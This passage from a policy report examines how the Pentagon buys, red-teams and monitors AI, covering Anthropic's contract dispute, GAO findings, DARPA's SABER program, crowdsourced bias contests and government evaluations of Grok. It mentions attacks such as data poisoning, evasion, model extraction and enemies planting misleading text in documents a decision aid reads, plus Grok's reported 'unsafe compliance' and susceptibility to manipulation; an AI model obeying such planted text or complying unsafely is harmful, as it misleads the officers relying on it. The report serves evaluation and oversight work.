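An AI lab can use its contract to limit how a customer uses its model. Anthropic's policy for defense users permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

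Anthropic based its limits partly on what its own testing had shown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave." In a public statement, Anthropic said that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." The company also argued that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

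The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty, because a commander planning an urgent mission might not know whether the company would consider the mission a breach of contract.

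According to the district court, Anthropic could not enforce the limits through its technology or see directly how the department used Claude. The limits therefore gave the public little assurance that nobody was using Claude for the prohibited purposes. Removing them does not make Claude any better at those tasks, and it leaves the department alone responsible for finding out whether Claude can do them.

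A contract could give the department the company's evidence without giving the company a veto. The company would disclose which military uses it had tested and where the model had performed badly. The department would agree to run its own test before using the model in those areas, and its own officials would judge the results. This would not settle Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, which does not depend on how well the model works.

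The legal dispute is unresolved. On March 3, 2026, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in department systems was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The military was still using Claude at the time, and the Washington Post article about its role in the Iran campaign appeared on March 4. On August 27, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that a risk designation under one procurement law was illegal. The department argued that the ruling did not affect a second designation under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

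On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the second designation 2–1. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, one judge in the majority had worried that the model was unpredictable, and the other called it "a fundamental black box." The dissenting judge had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

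Unpredictability is a reason to test any language model. The department conceded in the district court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, so whatever replaces Claude will need just as much testing.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second designation stands for now, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree to rehear the case.

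### What 13 federal purchases show

GAO's April 2026 study covers AI purchases by the Pentagon and three civilian agencies: the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA). GAO examined 13 acquisitions in depth, four of them military, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It chose the 13 for variety, so the results do not show how common any problem is. The July 2025 laboratory agreements came too late for the detailed review.

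GAO found that agencies faced several trade-offs, and the quicker choice often left them with less control over testing.

| Quicker choice | Alternative | What the quicker choice can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept AI features that a vendor offers | Define the need first and then seek vendors | Contract terms on AI, with a greater risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability |
| Sign an OTA | Use a standard contract | Transparency and accountability |
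| Order through an existing contract | Negotiate a new one | The freedom to add terms, including tests |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) learned about the last of these trade-offs from its Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities project, which used generative AI to help draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. Officials thought a new contract would take too long, so they ordered the service through an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA could still check the drafts for mistakes itself. Homeland Security had retired the project by February 2026, and GAO does not say why.

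A military command might add a language model to a platform it already pays for. If the original contract covers only the platform's speed and uptime, the integrator may have no duty to test the model's advice.

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, found it difficult to decide how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, said well-defined universal tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex. The agencies also lacked experts. Most posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division are vacant, so it can do little to make up for the shortage.

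Some agencies had useful approaches. GSA tests the performance of the models on its chatbot platform, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. In 2023 the VA retired software that screened veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. But VA officials did not write down what they had learned, although the department has several other AI projects for suicide prevention.

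FEMA made a similar mistake with software that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwellings and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for other FEMA offices using the same contract. A brigade that moves from the desert to the Arctic would need this kind of information about its own software.

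GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and share them with other agencies. All four agreed. The Pentagon had already planned a set of standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but it was still developing them in September 2025, more than three years after publishing the plan.

### Fast adoption and task-specific tests

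The case for quick adoption is stronger for new AI models than for most weapons. Newer versions are often better, so a long delay can leave troops with a model that makes more mistakes. People also discover uses and faults that no tester would think of. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more evaluation, agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

They nevertheless see two dangers in rushing. Officers may defer too much to a model that writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates, or they may stop using it after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. Training and testing need to address both dangers, so a trial should measure how often users accept good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice.

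Their figures on errors are less persuasive. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Current models are much more capable. Answering trivia from memory is also a different task from summarizing reports that the user supplies, so military testers need error rates for their own tasks.

Testers can get some evidence about a new model version within 30 days by running it and the old version on the same stored cases. Suppose that on 500 cases the new version corrects 20 of the old version's errors but makes 8 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would do at least this well only about 2% of the time, so it is probably better on average. Testers should still read the 8 new errors. If most of them mistake clinics for command posts, the old version may be safer for choosing targets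 even though it makes more errors overall.

The department can decide separately for each use when to adopt a new model. It could put the model on GenAI.mil within days for drafting documents that staff can check against their sources. In the Maven Smart System, it could keep the old version until the new one passed a comparison on stored cases and, if the change was major, a trial with officers. This delay would do less harm than delaying a new weapon, because the officers would still have a working system.

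Switching to a different laboratory's model requires a fuller trial, even if the new model scores higher, because it will make different mistakes. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, which makes Claude. Officers who worked with Claude may have learned to spot its typical mistakes, and they would need to learn those of its replacement.

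## Red-teaming under each arrangement

Running a new model on stored cases will probably miss its rarest failures. If a target-recognition model fails on one input in 10,000, a test of 299 random inputs has only about a 3% chance of including a failure. But an adversary who learns what triggers the failure can cause it repeatedly, so red teams search for such triggers.

### What a red team needs from a purchase

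A red team needs permission to attack. If a model runs on a company's servers, both the company and the government must give it, and the company's license may forbid customers from trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

The red team has to finish its first round of attacks early enough for engineers to repair what it finds and for the team to attack the repaired version before the fielding decision. It also needs a system representative of the one that will be fielded, such as Claude Gov instead of the commercial Claude, or the compressed model in a drone instead of the original in a data center.

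A red team with "white-box" access can examine the model's inner workings, while one with "black-box" access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. "Gray-box" access falls in between. White-box tests usually find more flaws in a given time, while black-box tests better show what an enemy without inside information could do. White-box tests can also be realistic, because an enemy may capture a drone or steal a model.

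Finally, an official must have a duty to respond to the red team's findings by ordering a repair, restricting how troops use the system or accepting the risk in writing. A red team's report can have as little effect as the bad test results for the Navy's infrared pod, which entered full-rate production anyway.

### Attacks on networks, models and operators

| Target | What the team tries to do | What the exercise can miss |
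|---|---|---|
| Computers and networks | Break in, steal data or stop the system working | A model that gives wrong answers although nobody has broken in |
| The AI model | Cause wrong outputs by altering what the model senses or the data it learns from | Whether people would notice the wrong outputs |
| The operators | Lead people to trust bad advice or ignore good advice | Weaknesses that the scenario did not include |

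The military has much more experience with cyber assessment than with the other two. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to potential contractors, set out six phases of cyber testing. The first is understanding the security requirements. Later, testers and program staff look for weaknesses together, and in the last phase a team acts as a real adversary would. For AI, the department had only isolated searches for vulnerabilities. It had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no range where they could combine physical, electronic and digital attacks.

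The Pentagon's AI testing manual had taken effect three months before that presentation. It requires live-fire tests to cover poisoning and evasion, as well as interrogation and extraction, which draw information out of a model or its data. The department had therefore required these tests before it had an established way to carry them out. Bastian, who was recruiting companies for a program to fill this gap, had some reason to emphasize it, but the manual's omission of generative AI also suggests that the methods were unsettled.

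In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said an enemy could attack an AI model directly or manipulate its surroundings, the sensors or the flow of data between components. A red team with access only to the model would miss the weaknesses outside it.

Exercises that test whether operators can be misled are less developed. DARPA has invited proposals for a simulated market in which researchers could observe whether AI agents adapt, collaborate or deceive. The agency was concerned that language models might pass hidden biases to users and impair the users' judgment. Researchers can rerun a simulated market many times, but to find out whether a tired officer would accept a false target, they would still need officers and a realistic scenario.

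### How the four arrangements differ

Test policy requires cyber tests for large cost-plus programs, as it does on every acquisition pathway, whatever the contract type. The six phases of cyber testing are meant to begin early, but in practice important tests can come late or not at all, as happened with the B-52 radar and the F-35.

Cost-plus contracts make extra red-teaming easy to pay for because the government reimburses the company for its help. The government still needs people to run the tests, and the Pentagon's independent test office has lost some of its cyber assessment staff. Congress has since prohibited the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams unless it certifies the decision to lawmakers, according to Legis1.

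Venture-backed companies test their own products and control access to them before a sale. Once the military has a product on its own networks, it can insist on more testing, as the Army did with the command-and-control prototype from Anduril's team. Traditional primes also restrict access to products they developed with their own money, so a company's financing matters mainly because it affects who holds the rights to the product.

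The US Army's Operation Jailbreak shows that a large customer can persuade companies to open up their products. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army asked defense companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems to get the machines to communicate. Because that was the purpose, this was not a red-team exercise. But a company that lets a competitor into its system for that purpose will find it harder to argue that a government red team is too great a risk.

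Under an OTA, the parties negotiate red-team access, but a program on an acquisition pathway still has to follow the testing manual. If the agreement omits white-box access, officials may be required to test the model against attack without having the right to examine its internals.

This difference could soon grow. The fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and add it to the standard defense contract rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI*. Those rules do not automatically apply to OTAs, so agreements officers would have to negotiate equivalent terms.

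The public announcements of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI laboratories described no red-teaming requirements. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argued that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the timescales of the four agreements. Her concern is fair for the use of these models in combat, but it applies less to the agreements themselves, which paid for prototypes that the Pentagon could still test before using.

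Rapid programs have no general permission to delay red-teaming until after fielding. When officials on the urgent pathway accept known faults, they are postponing the repair, not the test. The pressure to delay red-teaming comes mostly from the schedule, because a program that must start production within six months has little time to recruit a red team, let alone repair the faults it finds.

Some fast programs still get an early security review. The Army's command-and-control prototype was on the software pathway, and an official reviewed its security within months of the award. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy includes Swarm Forge, a project to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Its exercises could double as red-teaming if the units playing the enemy are free to attack the AI itself.

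### The crowdsourced pilots

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, has tried crowdsourcing the search for faults in language models. Its first contest ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, and offered money for examples of bias in open-source chatbots. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The first 35 researchers to submit five valid findings qualified for a second round with prizes, according to securingdev's blog post *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*.

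The contest's rules rewarded speed and quantity. A researcher with five minor findings would qualify ahead of one who had spent the month on a single serious flaw. This kind of contest is a good way to find the range of things that can go wrong, but the number of findings is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

For the next pilot, which the CDAO announced in January 2025, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military. They tested three popular language models on summarizing patient notes and answering medical questions. The participants invented realistic cases instead of using patients' records, and the organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* reports that the exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

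That is about four findings per participant, but the failure rate depends on how many attempts they made. About 10% of attempts produced a finding if there were 8,000, but only 1% if there were 80,000. Some findings may also have described the same fault.

A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that some of the biases related to demographics but disclosed little else and declined to name the models. Hiding the names made sense while people were judging the answers, but after the exercise it prevented hospitals and other buyers from learning which model had done worst.

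The published accounts do not identify any purchase that either exercise changed. The medical pilot could affect later purchases, because the CDAO planned to turn its results into benchmark datasets for judging vendors and a playbook for other offices. The datasets will have the most influence if contracts require vendors to meet a set standard on them and officials keep some of the cases secret.

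### SABER

SABER is DARPA's program to build a red team for battlefield AI that can serve as a model for others. It covers systems that recognize and classify what their sensors detect, but not generative AI. DARPA's *SABER* says the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because researchers have mostly tested attacks under tightly controlled conditions. The program will attack systems that have already been built, which may not be in service yet but could be deployed within one to three years.

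The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle will try to cross rough terrain while the red team tries to slow or stop it. In the second, the red team will try to make a drone fail its mission. Each exercise will include four experiments, after one, three, six and nine months, so that the team can improve its methods between them. Each experiment will last at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The organizers will vary how much the red team knows about the system, which should show how much each level of access helps.

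The program measures the red team's effectiveness, R, with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the normalized time and cost of creating the attack, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. R is higher when an attack does more damage or takes less time or money to create. The program aims to raise R to 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

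Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers an hour and an attack cuts this to 16, so P is 0.8. With equal weights, and T and C both starting at 1, R is 1.07. If the team then halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, R rises to 1.67, an increase of 56%. The team would have beaten its target without making the attack more damaging. Cheap attacks matter because enemies are more likely to use them, but officials deciding whether to field the vehicle would need to see P separately.

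SABER meets most of a red team's needs, but nobody in the program has to fix the problems the red team finds. Although the team will share feedback with the developers, making their systems more robust is outside the program's scope. Each system's program office would have to pay for repairs and decide whether to delay fielding.

The red team's contracts also affect its incentives. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*, a federal contract database entry, lists a cost-plus-fixed-fee award of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin in February 2026. HigherGov also lists an award of up to $3.9 million to BAE Systems on the same terms. The fixed fee does not reward a company for finding a serious weakness. Bounty contests have a different problem, because they can reward researchers for finding too many trivial ones. Both companies also make weapons, so DARPA would need to keep them from judging their own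 products or seeing a competitor's secrets.

In May 2026 another contractor, Kitware (2026), announced a two-year, $4 million award and described upcoming field tests. If the program's 24 months began with the February contracts, the first exercise would end around March 2027 and the second around the end of that year. The military could deploy some of the systems before then. Much of what the red team learns may also stay secret, because the exercises require a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

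### The government's evaluations of Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest recent case of a military purchase that followed a government evaluation. In February 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement giving Grok access to classified systems, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Two other agencies had reportedly raised concerns. Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that the National Security Agency had conducted a classified review. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for civilian agencies, had written a safety report.

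According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the GSA found that Grok's failures were not limited to unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations." Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the government's use of Grok, says GSA officials also warned that the model was susceptible to manipulation. A military decision aid has to resist manipulation because an enemy could plant misleading text in the documents it reads.

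One could defend the purchase by pointing to the phrase "unguarded configurations." The Pentagon could add its own safeguards, which might make a model that fails without them acceptable. To find out, a red team would have to attack the version that military personnel use. The GSA did not reject Grok, and an official there said the agency had followed its procedures and was keeping the model on schedule.

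Despite the known criticisms, the Pentagon announced on August 31, 2026, that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The evaluations may have led officials to add restrictions, but outsiders cannot tell, because one review is classified and the other became known through the press. The same press report said that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had resigned partly because he felt safety and governance had become an afterthought.

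### Secrecy, delay and a standing team

Companies and program managers have two reasonable objections to outside red teams. The first is secrecy. A list of a weapon's weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy, and a model's training data would be valuable to a competitor. A large public contest is unsuitable for a classified weapon. SABER protects secrets by using people with clearances, working on site and controlling publication. The medical pilot instead used fictional cases, so its participants could look for faults without seeing real patients' records. Many tests of language models could similarly use invented intelligence reports.

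A drawback of secrecy is that a small group of cleared specialists may think alike. Testers could let a wider group attack an unclassified version of a system, then have cleared staff check whether the findings apply to the classified one. This works only if the two versions are similar enough.

The other objection is delay, and SABER's schedule gives it some support. Proposals were due in May 2025, and the first contracts came nine months later. A program that wants to deploy a new language model within 30 days has no time to hire a red team first. A standing team would already have its contracts, clearances and tools.

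It could also spread its costs over many programs. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year to maintain, plus $500,000 for each assessment. Five assessments a year would cost $2.5 million each, while 20 would cost $1 million each. The GSA has already set up something similar for civilian agencies. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop in 2025 that the agency had created a safety team and a red-teaming method for approving "families" of models.

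In March 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", a common setup for testing any vendor's AI, under a program called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the government wanted the harness to run automated attacks, simulate poor network connections, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. It would work on classified networks and serve multiple programs.

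Such a system could repeat known attacks on every new model version with little added time or expense, which would answer most of the objection about delay. It would be less effective at finding new kinds of attack, and companies might learn to pass its tests. The officials recognized this danger when they asked for "gaming resistance." The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests of AI for specific missions, including red-teaming before deployment, instead of relying on vendors.

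Automation helps much less with testing drones and vehicles, which requires people and a test range. A team that assessed one system every two weeks could cover 26 a year. It would need more than 14 years to get through the 378 AI projects the department had reported by February 2026, even without retests. The team would have to concentrate on the systems whose failures could kill people and leave most office software to automated tests.

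Congress has ordered a partial version of this arrangement. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 creates a team, led by the CDAO, to assess AI models across the department. The team must assess major systems by 2028 and will disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). A model that the department buys in 2026 could be obsolete before the team assesses it.

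The CDAO is also an awkward choice to lead the team. The Pentagon's AI strategy puts the same office in charge of "eliminating blockers" to AI adoption, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. An office that has to deploy models quickly will find it harder to report that one of them is unsafe. The department could reduce this conflict by sending the team's raw results to the independent test office, whose director also reports to Congress.

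## Monitoring after fielding

Red-teaming and operational tests examine a system at one moment. Its error rate can change later, even if nobody alters the software, if the enemy adopts new camouflage, the unit moves to new terrain, or mechanics fit a different camera. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 publications to examine how organizations track such changes. It found broad agreement that AI needs monitoring after release, but few trusted methods for doing it. The study covers AI in general, and military users share many of the problems it describes and have some of their own.

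### The monitoring loop

A working loop has seven steps:

1. Log each input, the model's output and version, and what the operator did.
2. Establish the true outcome for a sample of cases.
3. Compare the error rate with the rate measured in testing.
4. Investigate any meaningful rise.
5. Correct the model, the sensors or the users' training.
6. Retest the corrected system.
7. Limit or withdraw use if the fault is still dangerous.

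Commanders may have to restrict a dangerous system at once, before engineers know what is wrong, so it helps to decide in advance how large a rise in problems calls for action and who will act. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organizations often have no clear plan for responding to anomalies.

Under the Department of Defense manual on testing AI, testers support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the model. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but if the cause was an operating condition such as snow, the earlier version will probably fail too.

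### Eight errors in 100 cases

Suppose an aid for identifying vehicles had a 5% error rate in testing. In the field, analysts establish the true identity of 100 randomly chosen vehicles and find that the aid got 8 wrong. If the cases are independent and the error rate is still 5%, the chance of 8 or more errors is:

P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k) ≈ 0.128, with the sum running from k = 0 to 7

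Chance alone would produce a result at least this bad about one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that the aid has become worse, though it justifies reading the eight errors closely. It is not reassuring either, because the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15% (95% confidence interval).

To reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, officials could collect 600 confirmed cases and raise an alarm if they found 40 or more errors. They would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate were still 5%, and about a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. With only 100 cases, they would have to set the alarm at 10 errors to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, and they would then detect the same rise only 28% of the time.

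A unit that confirms 20 cases a month would need two and a half years to reach 600. Ten such units could do it in three months by pooling their results, but pooling can hide a local problem. If the error rate stays at 5% in nine units and rises to 35% in the tenth, which is in the Arctic, the average is 8%. Officials who saw only the average might conclude that the aid had become slightly worse everywhere.

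Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If officials test each month's cases separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A running score, known as a cumulative sum chart, makes better use of the evidence. In a chart designed to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, each error adds 0.936 to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.064, but the score never drops below zero. The score tends to climb only if the error rate is above 6.4%, and officials investigate when it passes a limit chosen in advance.

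All this assumes that testers measured the original rate accurately. If the 5% came from 10 errors in 200 trials, the true rate could have been as high as 9% all along.

### Where military use breaks the loop

Many units have poor connections or do not transmit, to avoid detection. Their systems can store logs and upload them later, but a drone that explodes or crashes may destroy its log. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and gets logs from 80, of which 4 show a model error. The apparent error rate is 5%. If the model also caused half of the 20 losses without logs, the true rate is 14%.

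Secrecy can prevent the people who could fix a fault from examining it. An analyst may know that a model mislabeled a vehicle, while the developer's engineers lack the clearance to see the image. Participants in the workshops asked how to monitor AI on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. One answer is for cleared government staff to measure the errors and send the developer invented examples that reproduce them. The developer then has to rely on the staff's judgment of what went wrong.

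The hardest step in monitoring a model during war is establishing whether it was right. After a strike on a building, investigators may be unable to visit it, and aerial images can show that the building collapsed without showing who was inside. If the same kind of image misled the analysts before the strike, another one may only reinforce their mistake. Investigators also seldom learn about targets that the model missed. Even in civilian settings, correct labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable," according to research that Rao and colleagues quote.

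The choice of cases to check can also distort the measured error rate. If a model makes 1,000 identifications and 50 are wrong, its error rate is 5%. But if analysts establish the truth for 8 of the wrong ones and 92 of the right ones, perhaps because odd-looking cases attract more attention, the error rate in their sample is 8%.

Some warning signs can be detected without knowing whether the model's outputs were correct. Software can measure whether images from the field differ from the training images, a change known as data drift. A sudden increase in how often officers reject the model's advice is also worth investigating. But a model can perform well on unfamiliar images or fail on decoys that look familiar, and tired officers may stop rejecting bad advice.

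The Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems (DoD, 2026) recommends runtime assurance, among other methods. A separate program monitors the system as it runs and switches it to a safer mode if it breaks a set limit. The monitor can turn a drone around at a boundary without checking whether the drone has identified anything correctly, but it usually cannot detect that the drone has mistaken a civilian truck for a military one.

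### Who owns the data and pays for the work

A military's ability to use field data to repair an AI system depends partly on a contract that officials may have signed years earlier. FEMA could not share some of a mapping model's outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Officials on the military's Maven project struggled to determine which rights they would need to keep future purchases competitive. A military that cannot give its field data to a second company may have to keep paying the first one for repairs.

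Congress may strengthen the government's position. The House Armed Services Committee backed new right-to-repair measures in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (D'Urso, 2026, *FY27 NDAA Advances with New A-10 Oversight*). Such measures are generally meant to help the military maintain equipment without depending on the manufacturer. To do this for AI, the military would need logs, test sets and perhaps the trained model, as well as manuals and spare parts.

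The military also has reasons to withhold field data from companies. A Pentagon instruction on AI coding tools took effect in September 2026. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), it seeks contractual guarantees that vendors will not use government data or prompts to train public models or any others outside the department. A similar rule for decision aids would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the vendor from using the military's corrections to improve its general model. The contract could instead let the vendor retrain a separate copy of the model on government computers.

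Monitoring also costs money long after the purchase. If an analyst takes half an hour to establish the truth of each case, 600 cases take 300 hours. The military must also pay for storage and secure transmission. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring unless they already want it. A program manager who leaves it out of the contract saves money immediately, and the harm may not appear until someone else has the job.

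Retraining can be hard to fund because it may not fit a single budget category. Congress generally provides separate money for development, procurement, and operations and maintenance. One retraining run may both restore a model's old accuracy, which resembles maintenance, and teach it to recognize a new vehicle, which resembles development. A program with only one of these kinds of money may have to wait for the other, even though the engineers could do the work in a week.

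The table compares the usual position under the four arrangements, which can overlap.

| | Field data | Payment for monitoring | Retraining budget | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus contract with a prime | The government usually has broad rights to data it paid for, but must order delivery | The government reimburses monitoring included in the agreed work | Development funds at first, then often a support contract | The program's test plan |
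| Product from a venture-backed company | The license or contract decides, and the company may hold the logs | The company may pay in order to improve its product | The company's own money, a subscription or a new order | The company's judgment, unless the contract requires notice and a test |
| OTA | The parties negotiate access and ownership | The parties negotiate it, and funding may end with the prototype | The prototype agreement or a later production award | The agreement and any pathway rules |
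| Rapid fielding program | The contract decides, because the pathway does not settle ownership | Often the unit, through user feedback | Uncertain until the service decides to keep the product | The pathway's reviews and the program's test plan |

Monitoring is easiest to fund under cost-plus terms, but the system must still record the right data, as the F-35's unlogged in-flight resets show. A venture-backed company may collect data sooner because it wants a better product to sell. Anduril, for example, kept engineers in Ukraine. But the company can decide which failures to tell the buyer about. An OTA offers the best chance to write a complete monitoring loop into the deal, if the officials negotiating it know what to request. Monitoring matters most in rapid fielding because more of the evidence arrives after deployment, but managers have little reason to build a permanent data system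 for a program that might last only two years.

### What change triggers a new test

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Moving a weapon from the open desert to a crowded city could therefore require a new review, even if the weapon itself is unchanged.

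The directive lets officials decide what counts as a substantial difference. Many small updates could together transform a weapon without any one of them seeming to need a review. To catch such gradual changes, officials could compare each new version with the last one that passed a full review, as well as with its immediate predecessor. For decision aids, which the directive does not cover, programs set their own retesting criteria under the AI testing manual.

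The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would go further by requiring the department to set up monitoring before it fields an autonomous weapon or AI capability. The monitoring would cover changes in the system's environment, input data and use. The independent test office would have to make sure that covered systems were properly tested on every acquisition pathway, even if they were not on its oversight list. The bill would close a large gap, but the office would need many more people.

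The bill would treat each review as valid for three years and extend the approval to any "substantially similar variant." Three years is a long time for a language model that its vendor replaces every few months. The approval would cover a retrained model only if officials accepted it as similar enough. A separate provision calls for appropriate tests of further changes after the main operational test, as directed by the head of the test office. These tests could catch faults that the three-year reviews would miss.

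The size of the retest should depend on the change. A new screen layout might need only a short trial with users. After a camera is replaced, testers could collect new images and measure the error rate again. If a model is allowed to act without a person's approval, its old test results are weak evidence about the new risk, even if its accuracy has not changed. Contracts should also set a maximum time between tests, because troops can gradually change how they use a system without anyone deciding to.

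### Project Linchpin and tools for evaluating models

Project Linchpin, the Army's first AI program of record (an established program with its own place in the budget), is an attempt to build a shared system for updating AI. It is meant to supply a pipeline for developing and operating AI across Army programs, beginning with TITAN, a ground station that processes sensor data for targeting, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record* (2023). Its first contracts, for research and development, went to Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat and were worth $2 million combined.

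The Linchpin design presented in a briefing from CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon information center, separates labeling data, training models, and checking their performance. The Army adapts each model to a sensor and its users' needs, then runs it on equipment in the field. Keeping the three functions separate lets the Army replace a weak model without replacing the whole pipeline. It also lets the Army have a company other than the developer measure a model's performance.

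The Army has bought some test services separately. In May 2025 QinetiQ US, a defense technology company, received a contract worth up to $49.4 million and a $4.9 million order (ASDNews, *QinetiQ US Awarded $49.4M IDIQ and $4.9M Task Order*, 2025). The announcement mentions Linchpin. The work includes sensor kits for vehicles that represent the enemy at the Army's combat training centers, and hardware for operational tests of target-recognition models. A training center is a good place to monitor such models because the Army can check what each vehicle really was, but soldiers playing the enemy may use different camouflage and tactics from a real opponent.

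In January 2026 Striveworks, an AI company, announced another Army award to integrate its model evaluation service into Army systems. The company says this will give commanders "real-time clarity" about which AI to use. A display of test scores could help a commander choose between models, but the scores would be only as current as the confirmed outcomes used to calculate them.

The Pentagon had already tried to make AI test services easier to buy. JAIC, the predecessor of the CDAO, reported setting up purchasing agreements with 79 vendors, each worth up to $15 million. These agreements save time for programs that want outside testers, but they do not require reluctant programs to hire any.

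The government also publishes free tools for program staff, including the responsible AI toolkit in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. The toolkit has teams check whether they have a schedule and procedure for collecting new data, retraining models and updating the system. It also has them revise the documents that describe the data and model. Checking early could reveal that nobody has budgeted for retraining, but a checklist cannot fund that work or force a team to answer honestly.

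Methods for testing systems that keep changing are still developing. The independent test office sponsored research on the subject, including work on digital twins and a guide to testing AI, listed in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). The office's 2025 reorganization abolished directorates, including the one whose acting head was one of the research's sponsors.

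### Ukraine's combat feedback

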